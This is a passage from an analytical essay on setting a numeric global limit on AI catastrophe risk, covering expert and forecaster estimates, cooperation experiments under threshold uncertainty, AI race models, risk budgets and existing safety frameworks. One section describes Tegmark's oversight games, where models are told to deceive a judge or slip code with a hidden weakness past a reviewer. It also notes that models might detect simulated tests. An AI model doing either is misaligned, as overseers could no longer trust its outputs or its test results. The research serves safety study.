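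This contradicts the 2023 result less than it seems to, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about a harm that is nearly certain. But it does show that researchers disagree about which quantity governments should limit, even before anyone proposes a number. Most of them would not start with the probability of extinction.

### Experts against forecasters

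A survey respondent may spend a minute on the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried something more thorough, a tournament in which 169 people argued about such risks from June to October. Some were specialists. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. One question asked how likely it was that AI would cause extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Another asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

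| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction or near-extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction or near-extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about 8 for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

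Disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive accounted for part of the gap, but apparently not most of it. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Under that assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. The teams had also disagreed about whether an AI system would have any reason to attack people, whether it could reach those in remote places, and whether governments would regulate in time.

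The tournament's scoring shows how little evidence there is to test such forecasts against. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the later dates they rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the danger. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.24 per cent. People who are good at predicting others' opinions may also be good at forecasting events, but nobody has been able to check this over such a long period.

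The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts at intervals. In May and June 2026 it asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years, this time under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08 and 1 per cent. Arriving at a single number would first require settling how fast AI will advance, which is disputed.

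Individual researchers give both lower and higher estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from below 0.01 per cent, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent, for example, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (as quoted by MIRI), which needn't mean extinction.

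The estimates also cover different time periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent ones. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if governments neither regulate nor coordinate a slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent and gave no period. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 per cent chance over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, and a 70 per cent chance over three years is about 33 per cent a year.

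Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers had adapted the 2023 question and added the word "unimpeded", and people who attend such an event are not typical respondents.

The closest agreement so far is among AI models. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, with newer models agreeing more closely than older ones. But the models' training data probably included the human surveys, as Kauk acknowledges, and developers' training choices shape the opinions that models express, so the narrow spread could come from shared sources as easily as from shared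 knowledge.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states have a legal duty to reduce AI risk even though there is no scientific consensus on its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when the harm could be irreversible. Their argument gives governments a reason to act but, unlike the climate temperature goal, does not specify how much action would be enough.

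### What past incidents can tell

Insurers estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires. Regulators could likewise count AI incidents instead of relying on opinion, but they would learn little about the risk of catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe has happened and the record is short. Counting from the release of GPT-3 in 2020, large language models have existed for about six years. If the probability of catastrophe had been 39 per cent every year, the chance of six years without one would have been 0.61⁶, or about 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 39 per cent. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record one.

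The models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2020, and people have connected them to far more systems. The six years are therefore not repeated trials of the same thing, and a safe record with earlier models is not much evidence about the safety of more capable, more widely connected ones.

Smaller incidents are more common, and they show which safeguards fail and how. It is much less clear how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from their number. The count rises when more people use AI or when a new law requires companies to report incidents, even if each use has become safer, and it falls when companies don't disclose them.

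Even a serious incident could be a sign of either higher or lower risk. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some participants expected such warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a bad year for incidents might be followed by a lower risk of catastrophe. A hot year may also push governments to act on climate change, but it is not evidence that the planet has cooled.

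### Temperature is an imperfect measure too

A supporter of a numeric goal for AI could reply that this holds AI to a standard that the climate goal doesn't meet. Global average temperature is a rough guide to harm. Scientists are still unsure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, and the IPCC's likely range is 2.5 to 4°C. The average also hides large regional differences. The Arctic has warmed several times faster than the world as a whole, and a degree of warming does more damage to a poor farming country than to a rich one with air conditioning. Temperature barely reflects some harms, such as ocean acidification, which depends directly on how much carbon dioxide the water absorbs.

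Governments adopted the 2°C target without proof that it marked the edge of danger, so a lack of proof cannot by itself disqualify a number for AI. Climate change and AI both involve threshold uncertainty, which means not knowing at what level a danger sets in. Experiments suggest that this uncertainty makes cooperation harder.

Uncertainty about AI risk is larger than uncertainty about warming, and of a different kind. The top of the IPCC's range is 1.6 times the bottom. In the tournament, the median expert and the median superforecaster differed by a factor of 8 on extinction by 2100, after months of debate over an identical question. Climate scientists also agree that more carbon dioxide means more warming, whereas a more capable AI model could make some disasters less likely. Each year's measurements test the climate estimates, and scientists would correct *k* if the world warmed much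 faster or slower than the models predicted. A year without extinction doesn't correct a 5 per cent estimate of extinction in the same way, because such a year would be almost as likely if the chance were 0.5 per cent.

Governments could still pick a number for AI as a focal point, as cities did with the 50 km/h speed limit. Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure speed. For AI, governments would have to enforce the limit through something they can observe, such as training compute, test scores or spending, and then argue about how closely it follows the risk.

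## Experiments on cooperation towards a shared goal

Economists have studied how a shared limit affects cooperation, first with game theory and then with laboratory games in which students play for money. Nearly all of this work is about climate change, but AI raises the same problem of how a group can avoid a disaster when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

### Barrett's model of a treaty

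Economists usually treat emission cuts as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) asked whether fear of a catastrophe could change these incentives.

In the model, each country chooses an amount *q* by which to cut its emissions, and the cuts add up to *Q*. Each country's payoff is

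*bQ* − *cq*²/2, if *Q* reaches the threshold

*bQ* − *cq*²/2 − *X*, if *Q* falls short

Here *b* is what each country gains from every unit that anyone cuts, *c* determines how fast the cost of cutting rises, and *X* is each country's loss in a catastrophe.

Suppose everyone knows the threshold and *X* is very large. If the other countries are doing their share, a country that does slightly less saves a little money but brings on the whole loss, so it does its share too. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can gain by changing course alone. Every country doing little is also an equilibrium, because no country can reach the threshold by itself. The countries therefore have a coordination problem, which a treaty can solve by assuring each that the others will act. Barrett writes that in this case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

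Uncertainty about the threshold removes that enforcement. A country that does slightly less raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly. It keeps all the money it saves, while the other countries bear most of the added risk. Every country has the same reason to do less, so together they cross the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect in the model, because countries can base their decisions on the average loss they expect.

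Barrett's example has 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units. The countries are collectively better off avoiding the catastrophe if each would lose at least 50 from it, and self-interest is enough to hold them to the target if each would lose at least 421. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 590 to 610, an uncertainty of less than 2 per cent either way, the loss needed for self-interest to be enough rises to 8,703, about 21 times as large.

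### When players know the threshold

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would cooperate to reach a shared funding target. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a fund for climate action, which paid for a newspaper advertisement. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Even when the probability of loss was 90 per cent, only five of ten groups reached the target.

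Barrett blames this mainly on a rule against communication, and calculates that a treaty would have worked. If one player withdrew from it, the other five would do best to pay €84, leaving the last €36 to the player who withdrew. That player would end up with €4 instead of €20, so nobody would withdraw. Later experiments support the point about communication. Far more groups avoided the loss when players could announce their intentions, according to a review of earlier work in Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

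The incentive to contribute also depends on the probability of loss. At 90 per cent, a player in a group that gives nothing can expect to keep €4, compared with €20 in a group whose members all contribute their share. At 10 per cent, the player in the group that gives nothing can expect to keep €36, so giving nothing makes financial sense. AI experts and superforecasters disagree widely about the chance of extinction, so two governments that believed different groups could reasonably make opposite choices about the same treaty.

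### A ten-player example with an uncertain threshold

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) turns Barrett's model into a game. Each of ten players can put up to 20 chips into a common pot. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot pays each player 5 cents. If the pot falls short of the threshold, each player loses €15.

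Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150 and each plans to give 15 chips. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up the 5 cents it would have paid, for a gain of 95 cents. But the pot then falls short and the player loses €15.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, the players must give 160, or 16 each, to be safe. Holding back one chip raises the chance of disaster by one in 20, which costs each player an expected €15 ÷ 20 = 75 cents. The player who holds it back still gains 95 cents, for a net gain of 20 cents. The other nine lose 80 cents each, or €7.20 in total.

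The same reasoning applies to each player's six expensive chips. If everyone holds them back, the pot contains 100 chips and disaster is certain. Even a cheap chip then loses money for its buyer, since it costs 10 cents and returns 5. By this logic the pot ends up empty. The players, who began with €31 each, including €20 they could not spend on chips, end with €16. If they had all given 16 chips, they would have ended with €32.

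With a range of 145 to 155, a missing chip costs each player an expected €1.50, which is more than the 95 cents it saves, so cooperation can hold. The expected loss exceeds the saving only when the range is narrower than 15.8 chips (15 ÷ 0.95).

Barrett and Dannenberg tested five versions of a game on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups playing each version. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

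| Threshold | Result | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 groups removed the risk; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance of escaping | 80% |
| 140–160 | No group avoided disaster | 55% |
| 135–165 | No group avoided disaster | 46% |
| 100–200 | One group reduced the risk, by 7% | 18% |

The players gave more than the theory predicts, and many still bought their ten cheap chips. But cooperation broke down almost exactly where the model predicted. Pledges also became less reliable as the range widened.

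In a similar game two years earlier, the same economists had compared uncertainty about the size of the loss with uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it. Players who did not know how large the loss would be cooperated about as well as players who did. When players knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, the chance of avoiding disaster fell from 85 per cent to almost zero. If this carries over to AI, governments would gain more from learning at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely than from agreeing on how bad it would be. Nobody can yet give a credible range for that level, let alone one as narrow as 145 to 155.

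### A later replication

Governments meet repeatedly and learn as they go, whereas the Magdeburg students played for real only once. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people from an Australian university, in groups of six. Some knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The average chance of avoiding disaster was:

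- 90 per cent with a known threshold;
- 42 per cent with a range of $0 to $240 throughout;
- 38 per cent when the warning narrowed the range to $84–156;
- 61 per cent when the warning narrowed it to $108–132.

Uncertainty again did harm, though less than in the single-round game. The vaguer warning did not help, but the more precise one seems to have, although with ten groups per version the rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance. This offers some encouragement to people who hope that a serious AI incident would bring governments together, provided the incident reveals fairly precisely where the danger lies. An incident that only confirmed that AI is dangerous would resemble the vaguer warning. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues note earlier evidence that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

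### Targets, pledges and review

The closest laboratory parallel to the Paris Agreement is Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. In it, 195 students played in groups of five, and each group had 100 chips to contribute. If a group contributed 50 or fewer, every player was certain to lose €20. Each additional chip cut the risk of that loss by two percentage points, so contributing all 100 eliminated it. An expensive chip cost €1 and was worth 45 cents to its buyer but €2.25 to the group, so the players always faced a prisoners' dilemma.

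Each player proposed a collective target, and the median became the group's goal. The players then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages, seeing one another's choices after each. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either before the contributions, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect payouts.

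In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Review mostly affected what players said they would do. They proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew grading would happen before the contributions or at the end. Contributions rose most when grading came at the end, by 19 per cent, which cut the average chance of disaster from 84 to 62 per cent. Even that increase in contributions was only borderline statistically significant. A different laboratory version of pledge-and-review did raise contributions, perhaps because players could use pledges to find out safely whether their partners would cooperate.

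Groups that chose the maximum target of 100 chips gave 70 on average, and the others gave 59. This may be because cooperative people choose higher goals, rather than because higher goals produce more effort. Once the researchers accounted for players' pledges and what they expected from others, the target had no clear effect of its own on contributions. Every group had a target, so the experiment can't show how much worse groups would have done without one.

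Free riders made a clearer difference. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 most successful groups had one free rider in total, while the six least successful averaged 1.66 per group. Other players noticed and cut their contributions in the second stage.

These students could add up all the pledges in chips and knew that 100 chips would make them safe, two advantages that the parties to an AI agreement would lack. The students still fell short of 100, so giving AI negotiators a common unit and a safe total would not by itself get them to that total.

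### Students and governments

The students could lose €20 at most, and the organisers gave them enough money at the start that nobody could end up losing their own. A government facing a real catastrophe might try much harder to avoid it. It also has tools that the students lacked, such as trade sanctions, and will be dealing with the same governments for decades.

In other respects the games were easier than diplomacy. The players were identical, could see every contribution, and accepted the same odds. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real climate pledges are hard to compare, that far more than five countries must cooperate, and that polluting industries can move to countries that do less. The players' chips were also added together, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, which is impossible with weakest-link dangers.

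The finding that uncertainty about a threshold weakens cooperation is fairly secure, since theory predicts it and experiments in two countries found it. How wide the range of uncertainty must be before cooperation fails depends on the payoffs in each game, and nobody can apply the exact width to AI.

### Models and experiments on AI races

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a similar game about AI, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is that both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk,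 either outcome can be stable, so an agreement could help most there.

For two firms level with each other and with safety research, keeping pace is at least as profitable as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*) × *m*

where *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster that sums up the danger of racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *m* is the yearly growth in profits when both race. If racing raised profits by 20 per cent a year and safety research moved at half the top speed, the firms would prefer to keep pace only if racing carried a risk of about 10 per cent a year. The public would presumably want them to slow down long before that, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

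Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know where the safety threshold is. They find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until release. If Barrett's reasoning applies, uncertainty about the threshold would probably make restraint even harder to sustain.

That reasoning also applies to a dispute over what kind of game an AI race is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. Barrett's game with a known threshold has the same structure. This description is plausible if states must choose between racing all the way and not racing at all. But a developer usually decides whether to train a model somewhat more capable than the last one. Each step may add little risk and bring an immediate advantage, much like holding back one chip in the 140–160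 game.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put about 340 people into two-player races. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised the chance of a setback if they won. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more than players who were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis. The experiment does not test cooperation against a shared danger, because the setback hit only the winner, and the players had no common limit to agree on.

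### An agreed number as a focal point

Supporters of a numeric goal can answer that an agreement doesn't need a natural threshold, because an AI limit could serve as a focal point, as Jaeger and Jaeger argued for 2°C. A developer willing to stop at a certain level if its rivals did too would need to know which level they had in mind.

A focal point works well when the parties only need to coordinate. In a prisoners' dilemma, however, they can agree on a number and each still gain by breaking the agreement. Players in the 140–160 game could see that 160 chips would make them safe and were free to propose that target, but every group failed.

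Governments can change the incentives by adding a penalty for missing the numeric target. In that game, a player who expects everyone else to give 16 chips can gain at most 6 × 20 cents = €1.20 by giving fewer. A fine of slightly more than €1.20 for anyone who gave fewer than 16 would remove the temptation, even though the threat of losing €15 did not. The fine would work because it is certain and falls on the player responsible. Barrett's real example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty turned a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem. An AI agreement could try something similar, but only with a limit that inspectors can check for each developer.

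Parties may also disagree about which number to choose. A leading developer might prefer a high limit that protects its lead, and a rival might prefer one that lets it catch up. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites an experiment in which payoff differences of only 2 per cent made players coordinate less often than if they had chosen at random. It also argues that focal points can still help in some cases where interests differ. Governments can also negotiate, while players in such experiments must guess one another's choice.

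A number that is easy to agree on can still be too lax. In the Australian game, the groups that learned the threshold was between $108 and $132 mostly aimed for about $120, the midpoint, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have removed the risk, but only two of the ten groups gave that much.

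## A shared limit on the probability of catastrophe

A risk budget is a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe over a stated period, which governments could divide among developers or activities, much like a carbon budget. For example, they could set a worldwide maximum of 1 in 10,000 a year and give each developer or new model a share. Before releasing a model, the developer would estimate the probability that it causes a catastrophe, and an independent assessor would check the estimate. A stocktake would add up the estimates and subtract the limit to find the gap, as for emissions.

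Regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and rockets already use probability limits. Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI, but no government has adopted one.

### Dividing the limit

Suppose developers release 100 frontier models a year and each model gets an equal share. The share is 0.0001 ÷ 100 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million. If the risks are independent, the earlier formula puts the chance of at least one catastrophe at

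1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

which is the global limit. A world that used its whole budget every year for a century would run a total risk of about 1 per cent.

Equal shares would waste some of the budget, because a modest model needs far less than 1 in a million and the most capable one may need more. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a similar problem in rocket launches. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An operator can now offset more danger from debris with less from gas. AI developers could trade shares in the same way, though they would first have to agree on each developer's initial share, a question climate negotiators never settled.

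Older models would also need shares of the budget, because once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the model goes on adding risk every year. If each model stays in use for three years, the budget would be split among 300 models, leaving 1 in 3 million for each. The budget would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since the company could lose control of a model before releasing it.

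### When risks are correlated

Adding up the models' risks never understates the chance of at least one catastrophe, as long as each estimate is right. But if all 100 models have the same flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million, and the sum of 1 in 10,000 overstates the risk.

The sum can be too low if developers assess their models in isolation. One model might be able to design a pathogen but not run a laboratory, and another the reverse. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model poses almost no danger, even though an attacker with access to both models could do both tasks.

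Correlation causes the largest errors within the estimate for a single model. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which equals the model's share. If one trick defeats all three safeguards, the risk is 1 in 100, or 10,000 times the share.

Most current models of AI risk assume that their uncertain quantities are independent, seldom with good reason, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Dropping this assumption takes a lot of work because the number of possible correlations grows quickly. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs to check, and one with ten has 45.

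### What testing can prove

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet happened. If a system has gone *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule works because a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*.

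A developer would therefore need about 3 million trials without a catastrophe to show that a model stays within its 1-in-a-million share. A realistic trial would be an entire release, with real users, thieves and attackers. At 100 releases a year, 3 million trials would take 30,000 years. Simulated trials are faster, but they provide little evidence if the simulation leaves out what makes the real world dangerous or if the model detects the simulation.

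Engineers get around this by breaking a disaster into steps they can test separately. In the example with three safeguards, about 300 trials of each safeguard would be enough to show that it fails less than 1 time in 100. The 900 trials could then replace 3 million, but only if the safeguards fail independently.

The nuclear industry pioneered this approach. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In a fault tree, analysts start from an accident, such as a damaged reactor core, and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from one fault, such as a burst pipe, and work forward through the success or failure of each safety system, assigning a probability to every branch. Both methods require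 analysts to list in advance most of the ways the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts can do this for a reactor but not for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings.

### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Under the American nuclear safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, with a matching goal for cancer. At the accident rates of the 1980s, this allowed roughly 1 death a year for every 2 million people close to a plant. Because such deaths are hard to predict, regulators also use the frequency of serious damage to a reactor core as a stand-in, which engineers can calculate more easily. Such damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

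The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American goal, although not all of these reactors had to meet it. So the actual accident rate may be higher than the intended one even where engineers can list and test a system's parts.

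British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators started from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with roughly a tenth caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They set a target of 1 in 10 million for all such failures together, then assumed that a plane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them. The number 100 was admittedly arbitrary, but the total came from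 accident records, which AI regulators don't have.

Some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people. They draw a frequency-severity curve, or F/N curve, which shows the highest acceptable frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

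### How low should the limit be for AI?

Governments could start from the limit of 1 in a million a year that many regulators apply to an individual's risk of death. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction each year gives each person that same risk. The worked example allows a 1-in-10,000 chance each year, which is 100 times too high by this standard. With 8 billion people, that amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year.

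Extending a frequency-severity curve gives a much stricter figure. The British limit allows an average of 0.001 deaths a year (1,000 × 0.000001). Keeping that average when 8 billion lives are at stake lowers the limit to about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Nobody designed the curves for such an event, and it would be hard to show that any powerful technology met so low a limit.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has suggested a number in between. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if people accept a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that in testimony that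 December for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Russell again put the acceptable risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year and compared it with the background risk from asteroids. He would require developers to prove, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold.

The figure Russell starts from, the acceptable risk of a meltdown, varies between sources. The journalist Tanit Koch reports him using 1 in a million, and the American goal for core damage is even looser. His limit for extinction is also surprisingly close to his limit for a meltdown, only 10 to 100 times stricter, though extinction would kill vastly more people. But his point doesn't depend on the exact figure, because he was comparing it with company leaders' estimates of 10 to 25 per cent.

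| Basis for the limit | Global limit per year | Share for each of 100 models | Failure-free trials needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Usual limit for one person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| Russell's less strict figure | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| British curve, extended | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 800 trillion | 2,400 trillion |

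The choice of limit also affects how much disagreement among experts matters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the median AI expert's to about 1 in 2,600. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 a year, the superforecasters' estimate would be about half the limit and the experts' about four times the limit. Both estimates are far above Russell's limit, by factors of about 5,000 and 39,000. A very strict limit would avoid the dispute over estimates, but only because almost nobody's estimate would meet it.

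### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that people lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves. He named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. In 1945 some scientists feared that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton later said he had approved the test after calculating the odds of this as slightly below one in three million, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The story may be apocryphal, and the odds differ between versions by a factor of up to about 100.

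Tegmark and three of his students tried to show how such a calculation could begin. They treated human oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system, and had language models play four such games. One was a debate before a judge, and in another a model tried to get computer code with a hidden weakness past a reviewer. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if trusted models helped to supervise stronger ones in stages. With a gap of 400 points on a scale like chess ratings, the estimated success rate was 52 per cent for the debate, where a judge guessing at random would score 50, and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games. Tegmark has put the probability of losing control at 90 per cent.

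This method lets others repeat the games and challenge its assumptions. But the games are simple, the researchers told the models to be deceptive, and the result depends heavily on the size of the capability gap, so it is far from an estimate of the real-world probability. Tegmark told The Guardian that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, they would create the political will for global safety rules. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, though, if they had all used the same method and shared its errors.

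### The Seoul promises

Governments and companies came closest to adopting risk limits for AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation. Sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies could define these thresholds by estimates of risk, but also by model capabilities, safeguards or the circumstances of use.

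Many companies have since published safety frameworks, and nearly all based their thresholds on capabilities. A typical threshold is reached when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues consider such phrases too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks partly on whether they stated how much risk the company would accept. One framework, which scored 7 per cent on that part, never mentioned a risk tolerance, and the graders could only infer one from its descriptions of dangerous capabilities. They recommended that the company state a maximum for each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

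Legislators have tended to specify only the amount of harm. California's SB 53, for example, treats an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to assess the risk of such an event but doesn't set a maximum probability.

### Acceptable risk under the EU code

European rules go further. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major danger, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if it is. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's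 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company may express its risk estimate as a range of percentages and euros, or with a word such as "moderate" or "critical". For the main dangers, it must define its risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the important safeguard is that a company must set its criteria in advance and can't relax them when it wants to release a particular model.

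That constrains each company but does not create a shared limit. The code requires each company to judge the overall risk from its own model, and nobody adds the results together. If ten companies each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, all ten can comply while the total risk reaches about 1 in 1,000 a year.

Total risk can also rise unnoticed when companies measure only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' baselines include their own previous model and their competitors' models. Suppose the baseline is always the previous model, and each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier. After about 24 models, the risk could be ten times as high, although no single increase looked large. A fixed global risk budget would reveal the increase if the risk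 estimates were reasonably accurate.

### Using a risk limit to set capability limits

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They would instead use risk limits mainly to help set capability limits, because developers can more easily test whether a model exceeds those. A regulator or company would choose a limit on acceptable risk, model how a capability could lead to harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

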